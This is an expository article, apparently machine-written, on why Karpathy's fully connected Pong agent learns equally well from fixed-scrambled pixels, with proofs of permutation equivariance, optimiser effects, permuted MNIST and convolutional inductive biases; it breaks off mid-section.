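# Learning agents that ignore what their pixels mean, and how network architecture changes this

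## The Pong player that could not tell scrambled frames from real ones

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error without being shown the right moves. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and from time to time it receives a reward, a number that is high when things have gone well. Video games suit this research because they supply both the surroundings and the score. The agent sees a series of frames, which are still images, and each frame is a grid of pixels, dots of colour stored as numbers. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) presented what they called the first deep learning model to learn control directly from input of this size. They tested it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, including Pong.

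Pong is a simple video game in which two paddles, one on each side of the screen, move up and down to hit a ball back and forth. In May 2016, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy used it to teach reinforcement learning on his blog. The post, Karpathy (2016), *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains an agent written in about 130 lines of code. The agent moves one paddle and a program inside the game moves the other. The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when the agent misses it, and 0 in every other frame.

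### How the agent works

A full Atari frame has 210 by 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. Before any learning happens, Karpathy's published code reduces this to an 80 by 80 grid by trimming the top and bottom of the screen and keeping every second pixel in each direction. It sets the background to 0 and the paddles and ball to 1. Then it subtracts the previous frame from the current one, because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. In the difference image, the ball appears as 1s at its new position and −1s at its old one, while a paddle that hasn't moved is all 0s.

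These 6,400 numbers go into a policy network, a neural network that takes an observation, such as a game frame, and outputs a probability for each action. Karpathy's has one hidden layer of 200 units. Each unit multiplies every one of the 6,400 inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum on if it is positive and 0 if it is not. A final unit weighs up the 200 results in the same way and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1, the probability of moving up. If $x$ is the difference image written as one long list, $W_1$ the table of 200 × 6,400 weights and $W_2$ the last 200 weights, then

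$$h = \max(0,\, W_1 x), \qquad p(\text{up}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-W_2 \cdot h}}.$$

The network has 1,280,200 weights, all random at the start, so the untrained paddle just jitters. If the network outputs 0.3, the agent moves up 30% of the time and down 70% of the time, rather than always taking the likelier move. This lets it try different moves.

The policy gradient method turns random weights into useful ones. The agent plays while the program records every frame and move. After each point, the program adjusts the weights to make the moves more probable if the agent won the point and less probable if it lost. Karpathy gives the example of an agent that plays 100 games of 200 frames each and wins 12. The program makes the 2,400 moves in the won games more probable and the 17,600 in the lost games less probable. Many of these adjustments are wrong, since a good return early in a lost game also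 becomes less probable. But over many thousands of games, good returns occur in more wins than poor ones do, and the errors average out.

In symbols, the program moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \,\nabla \log p(a_i \mid x_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the move the agent made on seeing $x_i$, the gradient $\nabla$ gives the change in the weights that would raise that move's probability fastest, and $A_i$ is the credit for the move. In Karpathy's code the credit starts from the +1 or −1 at the end of the point and shrinks by one per cent for every frame further back. A return that settles a point 20 frames later therefore gets 0.99²⁰, about 0.82. (The moves after it, which changed nothing, get slightly more, so this really is a crude way to share out credit.) The code then rescales the credits so that they average zero, and pools the results of ten episodes, an episode being a match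 to 21 points. It applies them with RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of that weight's own gradient.

After three nights of training on a laptop, the agent was slightly better than the game's built-in opponent. It had played about 8,000 episodes, or roughly 200,000 games if each point counts as one, and the program had updated its weights about 800 times. The agent learned without ever using the fact that the 81st number in the list belongs to the pixel directly below the first.

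### The remark about scrambled pixels

After showing that his agent worked, Karpathy described what disappointed him about it. You can explain Pong to a person in a sentence, and the person already knows that balls do not teleport, that the opponent wants to win, and what it is to control a paddle. The agent starts without any of this knowledge. If someone randomly permuted the pixels in the frames, he wrote, humans would likely fail, but a policy gradient agent with a fully connected network, like his, "could not even tell the difference". Similarly, a person would have great difficulty discovering an arbitrary reward rule by playing, but the arbitrariness would make no difference to the algorithm. He was criticizing how little such agents know and how much brute force they need to make up for it, and he drew no conclusion about safety from either point.

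The remark was a thought experiment, and Karpathy reported no run on scrambled frames. His phrase "permuted randomly" is imprecise. It has to mean one random reordering of the pixels, chosen before training and applied to every frame in training and testing. If each frame were shuffled differently, the frames would no longer show where the ball was, and nobody could learn to return it. Karpathy was comparing two agents, each trained from the start on its own version of the game. He did not claim that an agent trained on ordinary frames would still play well after a sudden switch to scrambled ones.

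The trimming step in the code depends on where things are on the screen. If the original screen were scrambled, that step would keep an arbitrary fifth of the pixels, and the agent would lose information. The remark is therefore exactly true only when the scramble is applied to the 6,400 numbers that reach the network.

Under those conditions, the claim about the agent is right, but it was not new. LeCun (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, had already listed this as a defect of fully connected networks, noting that the inputs can come in "any (fixed) order" without affecting the outcome of training. This is because a matching reordering of the weights cancels any reordering of the pixels. Karpathy's claim about people was a guess. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021), which works with a Pong screen cut into shuffled patches, also calls the shuffled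 game especially hard for humans, which at least fits everyday experience.

### Two ways to wire a layer

The result depends on the network being fully connected. In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every input, so what a unit learns about a ball in the top left corner is stored in the weights for that corner and doesn't help it recognise a ball anywhere else. LeCun acknowledged that a big enough network of this kind could still learn to recognise a shape wherever it appears, but probably only by developing several units with similar weights at different places, which takes a very large number of examples.

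A convolutional layer uses a small window instead. In LeNet-5, the network for reading handwritten characters in the same paper, the first layer's window covers 5 by 5 pixels, so a unit needs 25 weights and one added constant. The layer applies the same 26 numbers at every position in the image to produce a map of where a pattern occurs. The first layer has six such maps, so it has only 156 adjustable numbers for 122,304 connections. If the image shifts, the maps shift with it. In Pong, once the network had learned to detect a ball flying up and to the right in one place, the same detector would work all over the screen. This depends on the pixels in a window being neighbours in the picture, which is no longer true once the frame is scrambled.

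Turning an image into one long list for a fully connected network keeps the same numbers in a fixed order, so anyone who knows the order can rebuild the picture. But the network has no built-in information about which entries are neighbours. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in lecture slides for a Stanford course, say that this flattening destroys the image's spatial structure, which is a little too strong.

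Machine learning researchers call such a hint an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data. A learner needs some such preference because many rules fit any finite set of examples. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) sort the common kinds of layer by the assumptions built into them about how inputs relate to one another. They rate the fully connected layer's assumption as very weak, since any input may combine with any other. The convolutional layer has built-in assumptions that nearby inputs belong together and that the same rule holds everywhere in the image. A learner typically needs fewer examples when such an assumption suits the data, but an unsuitable one can make the result worse.

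Karpathy's agent has only a weak bias about relations, but it has other biases too. Battaglia and colleagues point out that the optimiser and the choice of activation function (the step that turns negative sums into 0 in the Pong agent) also influence what a network learns. The agent is therefore more likely to learn some rules than others, but none of its biases depend on which pixels lie side by side.

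### Three things that "meaning" can mean

The claim that the agent does not know what its pixels mean is ambiguous, because "meaning" covers at least three different things here. The remark about scrambling bears directly on only one of them.

Layout is which pixels are neighbours and where each one lies in the image. In Pong, for example, the ball's pixels form one small block, and a ball near the top of the screen is far from a paddle near the bottom. A fixed scramble hides this layout but changes nothing else about the game.

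Object semantics is what the depicted things are and do. The ball bounces off paddles, the agent controls the near paddle and an opponent controls the far one. All of this stays true in the scrambled game, since scrambling changes only the display. People lose the game because they can no longer see the objects they know about. An agent can also be given object semantics without any layout. In *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM* (2025), a language model chooses moves in Pong from an English description instead of pixels. The description gives the positions of the two paddles and the ball, and the ball's velocity, as numbers.

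The intended referent is what the designer wants the agent to detect or pursue. In Pong it is the ball, which the agent should hit past the opponent's paddle with its own. An agent can score very well without tracking it. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents on ordinary Pong with the convolutional network that had become standard for Atari games. The agents scored well, and maps of the image regions that influenced their decisions looked sensible. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while leaving it in play, the agents failed even to catch the ball. The built-in opponent constantly follows the ball, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can follow the paddle instead of the ball. The researchers also built agents that choose moves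 from a list of named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. When they removed the opponent's position from the distances on that list, those agents had to rely on the ball, which corrected the fault.

"Go where the ball is" and "go where the other paddle is" both do well in training, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. These agents were convolutional and saw unscrambled frames, so they had the spatial layout, but they still did not learn to follow the ball as intended. It seems just as possible that a fully connected agent trained on scrambled frames could follow the ball, since the scrambling does not rule this out. Karpathy did not hide the opponent from his own agent, so we can't tell from his post which of the two it was following.

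Karpathy's Pong agent is outdated, and even in 2016 friends told him that convolutional networks would beat the built-in opponent more often. Agents that operate a computer from screenshots now run on large vision-language models, which have already been trained on pictures and text (*CUAAudit*, 2026). Some recent work on games also uses language models. In *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026), they propose and revise policies for a version of Pong reduced to five numbers. Karpathy's agent is still worth studying because it is simple enough that we can prove it is indifferent to how the pixels are arranged.

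His remark leaves two questions open. Does indifference to layout make an agent less safe, either because it fails more easily in new conditions or because people find it harder to check? And does using a different architecture, or training the agent first on other data, remove the indifference, and if so, for which of the three kinds of meaning?

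## Why a fully connected network learns equally well from scrambled pixels

LeCun observed that any reordering of the pixels can be cancelled by reordering the weights to match, so good weights exist for the scrambled game. This doesn't show that training will find them, or find them as quickly as in the original game. Building on a 2004 paper by Andrew Ng, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that most of the usual training methods will do so. The proof is short, and each step rests on an assumption that can fail, so it also shows when scrambling the pixels could affect learning.

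### What "equally well" means

Li and colleagues treat a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ as something that takes in a list of examples and returns a function. Each example is an input $x_i$, such as a frame, together with the right answer $y_i$. Let $g$ be a transformation of the inputs taken from a group, which is a set of transformations that includes the reverse of each member and the combination of any two. The algorithm is equivariant under that group if, for every set of examples, every $g$ and every new input $x$,

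$$\mathcal{A}(\{g(x_i), y_i\})\,(g(x)) = \mathcal{A}(\{x_i, y_i\})\,(x).$$

The left side of the equation applies the transformation to both the training examples and the new input, while the right side leaves both unchanged. A permutation-equivariant learner satisfies the equation for every reordering of the pixels. If its training images and a new image are all scrambled in the same way, the trained network gives the same output as if none had been scrambled.

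Neural networks start from random weights, so the same examples can lead to different trained networks. For a random procedure, the equals sign means that any given function has the same probability on both sides. This is stronger than requiring the same distribution of answers on each individual frame.

Learning equally well from scrambled pixels is a property of the training procedure, not of the trained network. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, warn against confusing the two, because a fully connected network's output generally changes when its inputs are transformed. A permutation-invariant network, whose output stays the same if the inputs are reordered in the middle of a task, needs a special architecture.

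### The proof

Scrambling a frame $x$ multiplies it by a matrix $P$ of 0s and 1s, with a single 1 in each row and each column, to give $Px$. Flipping $P$ over its diagonal gives $P^\top$, which undoes the scramble: $P^\top P x = x$.

Suppose there are two training runs. The ordinary run trains on frames $x$ and starts from first-layer weights $W$. The scrambled run trains on frames $Px$ and starts from $WP^\top$, which is $W$ with its columns reordered in the same way as the pixels. The later layers start with the same weights in both runs.

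The hidden units in the scrambled run receive

$$(WP^\top)(Px) = W(P^\top P)x = Wx,$$

the same sums as in the ordinary run. Everything later in the network depends on the frame only through these sums, so the two networks give the same output and make the same error.

The next step concerns the gradient. Let $\delta$ list how much the error would change if each hidden unit's sum rose slightly. The gradient for the weight between a pixel and a unit is the pixel's value times that unit's entry in $\delta$, so the whole table of gradients is $\delta x^\top$. In the scrambled run $\delta$ is the same, because the sums and the later weights are the same, and the table is

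$$\delta (Px)^\top = \delta x^\top P^\top.$$

This is the ordinary gradient with its columns reordered. If training takes a step of size $\eta$ against the gradient, the new weights in the scrambled run are

$$WP^\top - \eta\,\delta x^\top P^\top = (W - \eta\,\delta x^\top)\,P^\top.$$

So after one update, the scrambled network is still the ordinary network with its columns reordered. By induction, the same is true after every update. The argument also holds for a batch of examples, because the gradients add up.

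So far, we have chosen the scrambled run's starting weights using knowledge of the scramble, but a real run draws them without that knowledge. Suppose the first-layer weights are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is a separate random draw from the same distribution. The probability of a whole table of weights is then the product of the probabilities of its entries. Reordering the entries doesn't change the product, so $WP^\top$ is exactly as likely as $W$. Therefore, for every run on ordinary frames, there is an equally likely run on scrambled frames with the same errors at every step and the same answers at the end.

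Li and colleagues state this as a general theorem with three conditions, which they call "natural and almost necessary". First, the network must be able to compensate for the transformation by changing its weights. Second, applying the transformation before or after a training update must give the same result. Third, the transformation must leave the distribution of starting weights unchanged. Only the first condition depends on the layer being fully connected. A convolutional layer fails it because, after a typical scramble, the reordered weights no longer form one small window repeated across the image.

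The theorem is about probabilities, so it does not predict that a run on ordinary frames and a run on scrambled frames will match if they share a random seed. The seed sets the starting weights by position in the input list, regardless of which pixel is there, so the two runs will differ as two ordinary runs with different seeds do. Rounding adds small differences too, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Neither effect gives the ordinary frames an advantage.

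### One update by hand

Consider a network built like the Pong agent's, but with three pixels and two hidden units. The difference image is $x = (1, 0, -1)$ and the weights are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.2 & -0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = (1,\, -1.5).$$

The hidden units' sums are 0.6 and 0.4. Both sums are positive, so they pass on unchanged. The final total is 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0, which gives a 0.5 probability of moving up.

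Suppose that the agent moves up and wins the point, with a credit of 1. Training should now make this move more probable. The gradient of log p(up) with respect to the final total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Multiplying by $W_2$ gives 0.5 and −0.75 for the two hidden units, and multiplying those by the pixel values gives the gradient for $W$. With a step of 0.2 in the direction of the gradient,

$$W + 0.2\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & -0.5 \\ -0.75 & 0 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 & -0.2 \\ 0.15 & 0.4 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}.$$

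The same step changes $W_2$ to (1.06, −1.46). If the frame appears again, the agent moves up with probability 0.67.

Now let the scramble move the third pixel to the front, so that the frame becomes $(-1, 1, 0)$. Moving the third column of $W$ to the front as well gives hidden sums of 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, as before, and the probability is again 0.5. The update is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 0.5 & 0.2 \\ -0.1 & 0.3 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} + 0.2\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.75 & -0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.05 & 0.15 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

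These are the ordinary run's new weights with the third column moved to the front, and the probability of moving up rises to the same 0.67.

### An agent that makes its own training data

Li and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed set of examples, but a Pong agent produces its own frames by playing. If the scrambled agent made one different move early on, it would see and learn from different frames from then on. The induction therefore has to cover each move as well as each update.

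The two agents again start from matching weights, with the same random numbers for choosing moves and for anything random in the game. The game begins in the same state for both, so they compute the same probability of moving up on the first frame. They also draw the same random number, so they make the same move. The game's response depends on the move, not on how the screen was presented to the agent, so both agents reach the same next state and receive the same reward. This repeats on every frame, so both agents play the same ten episodes, one seeing ordinary frames and the other scrambled frames.

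The credit for each move depends only on the rewards and their timing, so it is also the same for both agents. Their policy gradients therefore differ only in the order of the first-layer columns, and after the update their weights still match except for that order. Li and colleagues note that their theorem extends to updates that are random or depend on the whole history of the run, provided each update still has the required symmetry.

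Without the shared random numbers, the two agents play different games, but any particular history of games is equally likely for both. They therefore have the same expected score after any number of updates, and the same chance of never learning at all. The scrambled agent never works out the scramble, so it needs no extra frames to do so. Both agents are also equally likely to develop any particular fault. For example, if a tenth of ordinary training runs ended with an agent that followed the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, a tenth of the scrambled runs would as well.

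This requires the reward to come from the game itself. If a designer instead calculated rewards by running a program meant for ordinary pictures on the scrambled ones, the two agents would be trained on different tasks.

### Rotations, sign flips and the Pong agent's optimiser

The proof above used plain gradient steps, whereas Karpathy's agent used RMSProp, which scales every weight's step separately. The choice of optimiser affects which transformations the learner ignores. Li and colleagues list the main cases for fully connected networks:

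| Change to the inputs | Training methods that ignore it | Required starting weights in the first layer | Allowed penalty on large weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flip: some inputs are multiplied by −1 | AdaGrad, Adam | Distribution symmetric about zero | Any ℓp norm |
| Permutation: the inputs are reordered | AdaGrad, Adam | Independent and identically distributed | Any ℓp norm |
| Orthogonal: the input space is rotated or reflected | Stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum | Independent draws from one Gaussian | ℓ2 norm only |
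| Linear: any invertible mixture of the inputs | Newton's method | All zero | None |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent applied to small random batches, and momentum carries over part of the previous step. AdaGrad and Adam are adaptive optimisers, which adjust each weight's step using that weight's past gradients. A Gaussian is the bell curve, and an ℓp norm is one of a family of measures of how large a list of weights is. Reorderings and sign flips are special cases of orthogonal changes, so plain SGD starting from Gaussian weights is also unaffected by them.

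Rotating the input space generally replaces every input with a weighted mixture of many pixels, while keeping the distances between frames the same. This differs from turning the picture on its side, which would only reorder the pixels. After a random rotation of Pong's 6,400 inputs, a ball in one corner would slightly affect nearly every input. Plain SGD would still learn equally well, so it doesn't depend on each input corresponding to a single pixel, let alone on how the pixels are arranged. Li and colleagues explain that the predictions of such a learner depend on a new input only through its inner products with the training inputs. (The inner product of two frames is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products, which roughly measures how much they overlap.) Rotating all the frames together leaves every inner product unchanged.

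RMSProp does not ignore rotations. For each weight it keeps a running average $v$ of the squared gradient $g^2$ and takes a step proportional to $g$ divided by the square root of $v$:

$$v \leftarrow \rho v + (1-\rho)\,g^2, \qquad \text{step} = \eta\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\rho$ sets how slowly the average forgets and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a scramble reorders the gradients, it reorders their squares, the averages and therefore the steps in the same way, which is all the induction needs. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), a study of networks that learn modular addition, uses this argument for Adam and similar optimisers with memory. Flipping a sign is harmless too, because it leaves the square unchanged and reverses the step.

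A rotation, however, mixes the gradients before RMSProp squares them. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, RMSProp's first step has the same size $c$ for every weight with a nonzero gradient, so a unit with two inputs and gradient (1, 0) takes the step $(c, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees changes the gradient to (0.71, 0.71) and the step to $(c, c)$. Rotated back, that step points in the original direction but is 41% longer, so the two runs differ after the first update.

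Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls (2026), in *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations*, proved that this boundary is exact for standard Adam: the only orthogonal changes that don't affect it are those made up of reorderings and sign flips. They also compared Adam with plain gradient descent numerically, fitting functions with 8 to 128 adjustable numbers in two coordinate systems related by an orthogonal change. With gradient descent, the two versions agreed to within about 5 parts in 10¹⁵, which is rounding error. With Adam, they differed from the first step. The result does not show which version learns better. RMSProp is essentially Adam without momentum and without a correction that is the same for every weight, so it belongs with Adam and AdaGrad in the table.

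Karpathy's code draws the first-layer weights independently from one Gaussian, so his agent meets the conditions for learning equally well when its inputs are reordered or their signs are flipped. Rotating the input vector would affect its learning only because it trains with RMSProp. Abbe and Boix-Adserà note that a Gaussian-initialised network also becomes sensitive to rotations, but not to reorderings, when it is given skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer. Karpathy's remark about scrambled pixels holds with either RMSProp or skip connections, because scrambling only reorders the pixels.

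### What breaks the result

The result fails if any step before the network depends on a pixel's position, as cropping the Pong screen does. The rest of Karpathy's preprocessing doesn't affect the result. Subtracting the previous frame and setting the background to 0 both apply the same rule to every pixel, so they can be done before or after the scramble.

Unequal starting weights break it as well. Suppose a programmer gives larger starting weights to pixels near the middle of the screen, where the ball often is. After a scramble, those weights would belong to arbitrary pixels, and learning could be slower. This condition matters because, according to an earlier proof cited by Abbe and Boix-Adserà, a network with specially built modules and carefully assigned starting weights can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, presumably including one that looks for neighbouring pixels.

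Pretrained weights are an extreme case of unequal starting weights. Earlier training has matched each column of weights to a particular pixel, and scrambling breaks that match. A fully connected network trained on ordinary images and then fine-tuned on Pong would therefore generally be affected by scrambling, even though it has the same wiring as a network that is unaffected.

Image augmentation is easier to overlook because it changes neither the network nor its starting weights. Programmers often make extra training images by shifting the originals a few pixels to one side. Shifting a scrambled frame moves each value to a place unrelated to its neighbours in the picture, so the result is not a scrambled version of the shifted frame. The extra images would be useful in the ordinary run but mostly noise in the scrambled one. Shifting the frames before scrambling them makes the two runs equal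 again, but it uses knowledge of the pixel layout to make the data.

### Scrambling before training and scrambling after it

The definition of equivariance applies the same $g$ to the training examples and the new input, so it does not cover a network that was trained on ordinary frames and then receives scrambled ones. That network's first-layer weights are fixed in the original pixel order, so its hidden units receive $WPx$ instead of $Wx$.

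After its update on the ordinary frame (1, 0, −1), the three-pixel network moved up with probability 0.67. If the same network receives the scrambled frame (−1, 1, 0), its hidden sums are −0.4 and 0.25. The first unit switches off and the probability of moving up falls to 0.41, so the other move is now more likely, even though the game is in the same state.

In the full game, the damage should be much greater. A unit that had learned to respond to the ball along a certain path would now apply its 6,400 weights to arbitrary pixels, so its sum would have little to do with the ball. A trained agent would probably play about as badly as an untrained one, except where its choices depended on something the scramble preserves, such as the total number of bright pixels. Someone who knew the scramble could repair the agent at once by reordering the columns of $W$, but otherwise the agent would have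 to learn again.

Karpathy's comparison with people sets the agent and the person different tests. A person playing scrambled Pong has already spent a lifetime looking at ordinary scenes, while the agent trains on scrambled pixels from the start. This difference could 

explain why the agent succeeds where the person would likely fail. A fairer comparison would use an agent that had been trained on ordinary images before its pixels were scrambled.

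### Permuted MNIST

Researchers in continual learning, who study how networks cope with one task after another, have built a standard test on this property, called permuted MNIST. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, each a 28-by-28-pixel image labeled from 0 to 9. Applying the same random scramble to every image creates a new task, and there are more possible scrambles than anyone could use. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes permuted MNIST as a widely adopted benchmark and cites its use by Kirkpatrick and colleagues in 2017 and Dohare and colleagues in 2024.

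The theorem guarantees that all these tasks are equally hard for a newly initialised fully connected network, so the researchers can train one network on hundreds of scrambles in a row and compare its accuracy on early and late tasks. If accuracy falls, the cause must be the effect of earlier training on the network, because the later tasks are no harder for a new one. The researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. If the tasks used different sets of photographs, accuracy might fall just because the later photographs were harder to classify.

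A typical experiment, in *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), follows the design of Dohare and colleagues. A network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units each goes through 800 tasks. It trains on each of the 60,000 images once per task, for 48 million image presentations in all. *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* used a network of the same size, whose test accuracy fell steadily from task to task.

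*Can We Understand Plasticity Through Neural Collapse?* (2024) uses a fully connected network because scrambling removes the spatial information that a convolutional network needs. The unscrambled digits would be unusually easy for a convolutional network, and its results on scrambled digits would partly reflect the mismatch between network and data.

*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reaches a related conclusion using an idealised model of very wide networks, in which learning depends on a table of similarities between images. It shows that a new scramble leaves the expected table unchanged, so the scrambles do not cause the loss of plasticity. The paper attributes the loss to earlier tasks, which leave the network with too few independent features to learn the next one well. For a newly started network of any width, the equivariance proof shows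 that all scrambles are equally hard to learn, on average over the random starting weights.

The tasks are equally difficult, but they are still related. They all use the same ten labels, and scrambling an image does not change how much ink the digit contains or how the pixel values are distributed. *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (2026), which applies the same test to MNIST and to a similar set of clothing images, points out that a network could learn the label structure and the input statistics on one task and benefit from them on the next. A trained network may therefore start a new scramble with an advantage over an untrained one, even though what it learned about particular pixels no longer applies.

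## What a convolutional network assumes about images

A large enough fully connected network can compute anything that a convolutional one can. It gives the same outputs if most of its weights are zero and the rest repeat in the right places. Li and colleagues point out that the success of convolutional networks must therefore come from which functions training finds, rather than which ones the networks can represent. Convolution steers training through an architectural prior, an inductive bias built into the network's wiring before it sees any data. This prior combines three assumptions, each of which can be right or wrong for a given task.

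### Locality, weight sharing and pooling

Locality is the assumption that useful patterns are small. Each unit takes input from a small window of neighbouring pixels, and its weights for all other pixels are fixed at zero. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, calls this an infinitely strong prior, since training cannot change those zeros.

A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position. This weight sharing assumes that a pattern matters in the same way wherever it appears. A locally connected layer also uses small windows, but with separate weights at each position, so comparing both with a fully connected layer shows how many weights the small windows remove and how many sharing removes.

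Suppose a layer uses 5 by 5 windows to produce eight maps from an 80 by 80 image, like the Pong agent's input. A border of zeros around the image lets a window be centered on every pixel, so the layer has 8 × 6,400 = 51,200 outputs. The weight counts below leave out the added constants.

| Layer with 51,200 outputs | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 51,200 × 6,400 | 327,680,000 |
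| Locally connected | 51,200 × 25 | 1,280,000 |
| Convolutional | 8 × 25 | 200 |

Locality divides the number of weights by 256, and sharing divides it by another 6,400. (Karpathy's agent also has 1,280,000 weights in its first layer, but they produce only 200 outputs.)

The third assumption is that large patterns consist of smaller ones. Convolutional networks stack several layers, often with pooling in between, which replaces each small block of a map, typically 2 by 2, with its largest value or its average. With 5 by 5 windows and 2 by 2 pooling after each layer, a unit in the second convolutional layer depends on 14 by 14 pixels of the image, and a unit in the third depends on 32 by 32. A later unit can respond to a whole shape by combining the edges and corners that earlier units detected.

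Pooling also discards information about exactly where a pattern was. This helps a network name the object in a photograph, but it could make a Pong agent fail. If the network averaged each of its final maps over the whole screen, its output would show that a ball was moving up and to the right but hardly anything about where the ball was, so the agent couldn't place its paddle. Convolutional agents for Atari games therefore end in fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for each position.

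### Five examples against 640

Having fewer weights does not prove that a network needs fewer training examples. The number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy is called its sample complexity, and Li and colleagues proved a gap in sample complexity on some tasks.

In one of these tasks, the learner has to tell two textures apart. Each image is a row of $d$ pixels bent into a ring, so that the last pixel is next to the first. Two pixels are white and the rest are black. In half of the possible images the white pixels touch, and in the other half one black pixel separates them.

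Li and colleagues proved that any permutation-equivariant learner needs at least $d/10$ examples to bring its average error down to a quarter. A small convolutional network needs at most

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\delta} + 2$$

examples to make no errors at all, where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. With the Pong agent's 6,400 inputs and $\delta = 1/8$, the numbers are 640 and 5.

The proof of the lower bound uses the learner's equivariance. Let $i$ be a position far from every white pixel in the training set. The image with white pixels at $i$ and $i+1$ belongs to the touching class, and the image with white pixels at $i$ and $i+2$ belongs to the separated class. Swapping pixels $i+1$ and $i+2$ turns one image into the other. Every training image is black at both of those pixels, so the swap leaves the training set unchanged. A permutation-equivariant learner must then give each answer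 with the same probability on both images. Since the correct answers differ, its expected accuracy across the two images is at most one half.

Each training image rules out at most five of the 6,400 possible positions $i$, so more than half of them remain after fewer than 640 examples. A learner that guesses on more than half of the images gets more than a quarter of all images wrong.

The convolutional network in the proof has a window of two pixels, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. It squares the result at each position and adds up the squares around the ring. The total is

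$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + (w_1+w_2)^2 \quad\text{for a touching pair}, \qquad 2w_1^2 + 2w_2^2 \quad\text{for a separated pair},$$

wherever the pair lies. If the network classifies one example of each kind correctly, it classifies all 12,800 possible images correctly. It can fail only if all its training examples are of the same kind, and with five examples the chance of that is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16.

The theorem concerns a one-dimensional ring of 6,400 pixels, not an 80 by 80 picture. Li and colleagues say the proof extends easily to two dimensions and to longer patterns, though the fraction 1/10 would presumably change, because it depends on how many positions each example rules out. The figure of 640 is only a minimum, and a real fully connected network may need many more examples. But the figure of 5 makes convolution look better than it is, because the window, the squaring and the adding up all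 suit this task perfectly.

### The larger gap for learners that ignore rotations

Under plain stochastic gradient descent, a fully connected network is also indifferent to rotations of the input space, and Li and colleagues proved that this can cost far more examples. In their main theorem, the input is a list of $2d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the label depends on which half of the list has the larger sum of squares:

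$$y = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2 > x_{d+1}^2 + \dots + x_{2d}^2, \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

To get below a certain fixed error, any rotation-indifferent learner needs a number of examples proportional to $d^2$, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that does not depend on $d$.

This is because a rotation-indifferent learner that can learn the rule from a given number of examples can learn every rotated version of it from the same number. Specifying one of those versions takes about $d^2/2$ independent numbers, and each label provides at most one bit of information.

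This theorem leaves the constant in front of $d^2$ unspecified, so it gives no figure for a particular image size. A variant does. Here the learner has to predict a weighted sum of the squares of $d$ inputs, and a rotation-indifferent learner needs at least

$$\frac{d(d+3)}{2}(1-\varepsilon) - 1$$

examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining squared error as a share of the average squared answer. For 6,400 inputs and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, that is more than ten million examples. A convolutional network needs about 6,400.

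However, neither result has much to do with neighbouring pixels, because both proofs use a convolutional window one pixel wide and independent inputs, which have no spatial structure to exploit. The convolutional network's advantage in the main theorem comes from processing all the inputs within each half in the same way and adding up their squares.

The experiment that accompanies the theorem also doesn't test whether convolution's assumptions about layout suit photographs. Li and colleagues labelled 32 by 32 colour images according to whether the first colour channel had a larger norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values) than the second, and scrambling an image's pixels would not change that label. Convolutional networks with ten channels in their hidden layers consistently did better than fully connected networks with thousands of units per layer. This was true both on random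 noise and on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, so the gap isn't peculiar to Gaussian noise.

Karpathy's agent trained with RMSProp, which is not indifferent to rotations, so only the smaller, linear bound covers a learner of its type.

### How much locality and weight sharing each contribute

Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, object that Li and colleagues' sum-of-squares rule does not resemble real vision. In a photograph labelled "cat", the cat can appear anywhere and fills only part of the picture, and the rest is irrelevant background. To imitate this, their own task uses images made of $k$ patches of $d$ pixels each. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, plus noise, and the other patches contain only noise. The learner has to tell whether the image contains the pattern or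 its negative.

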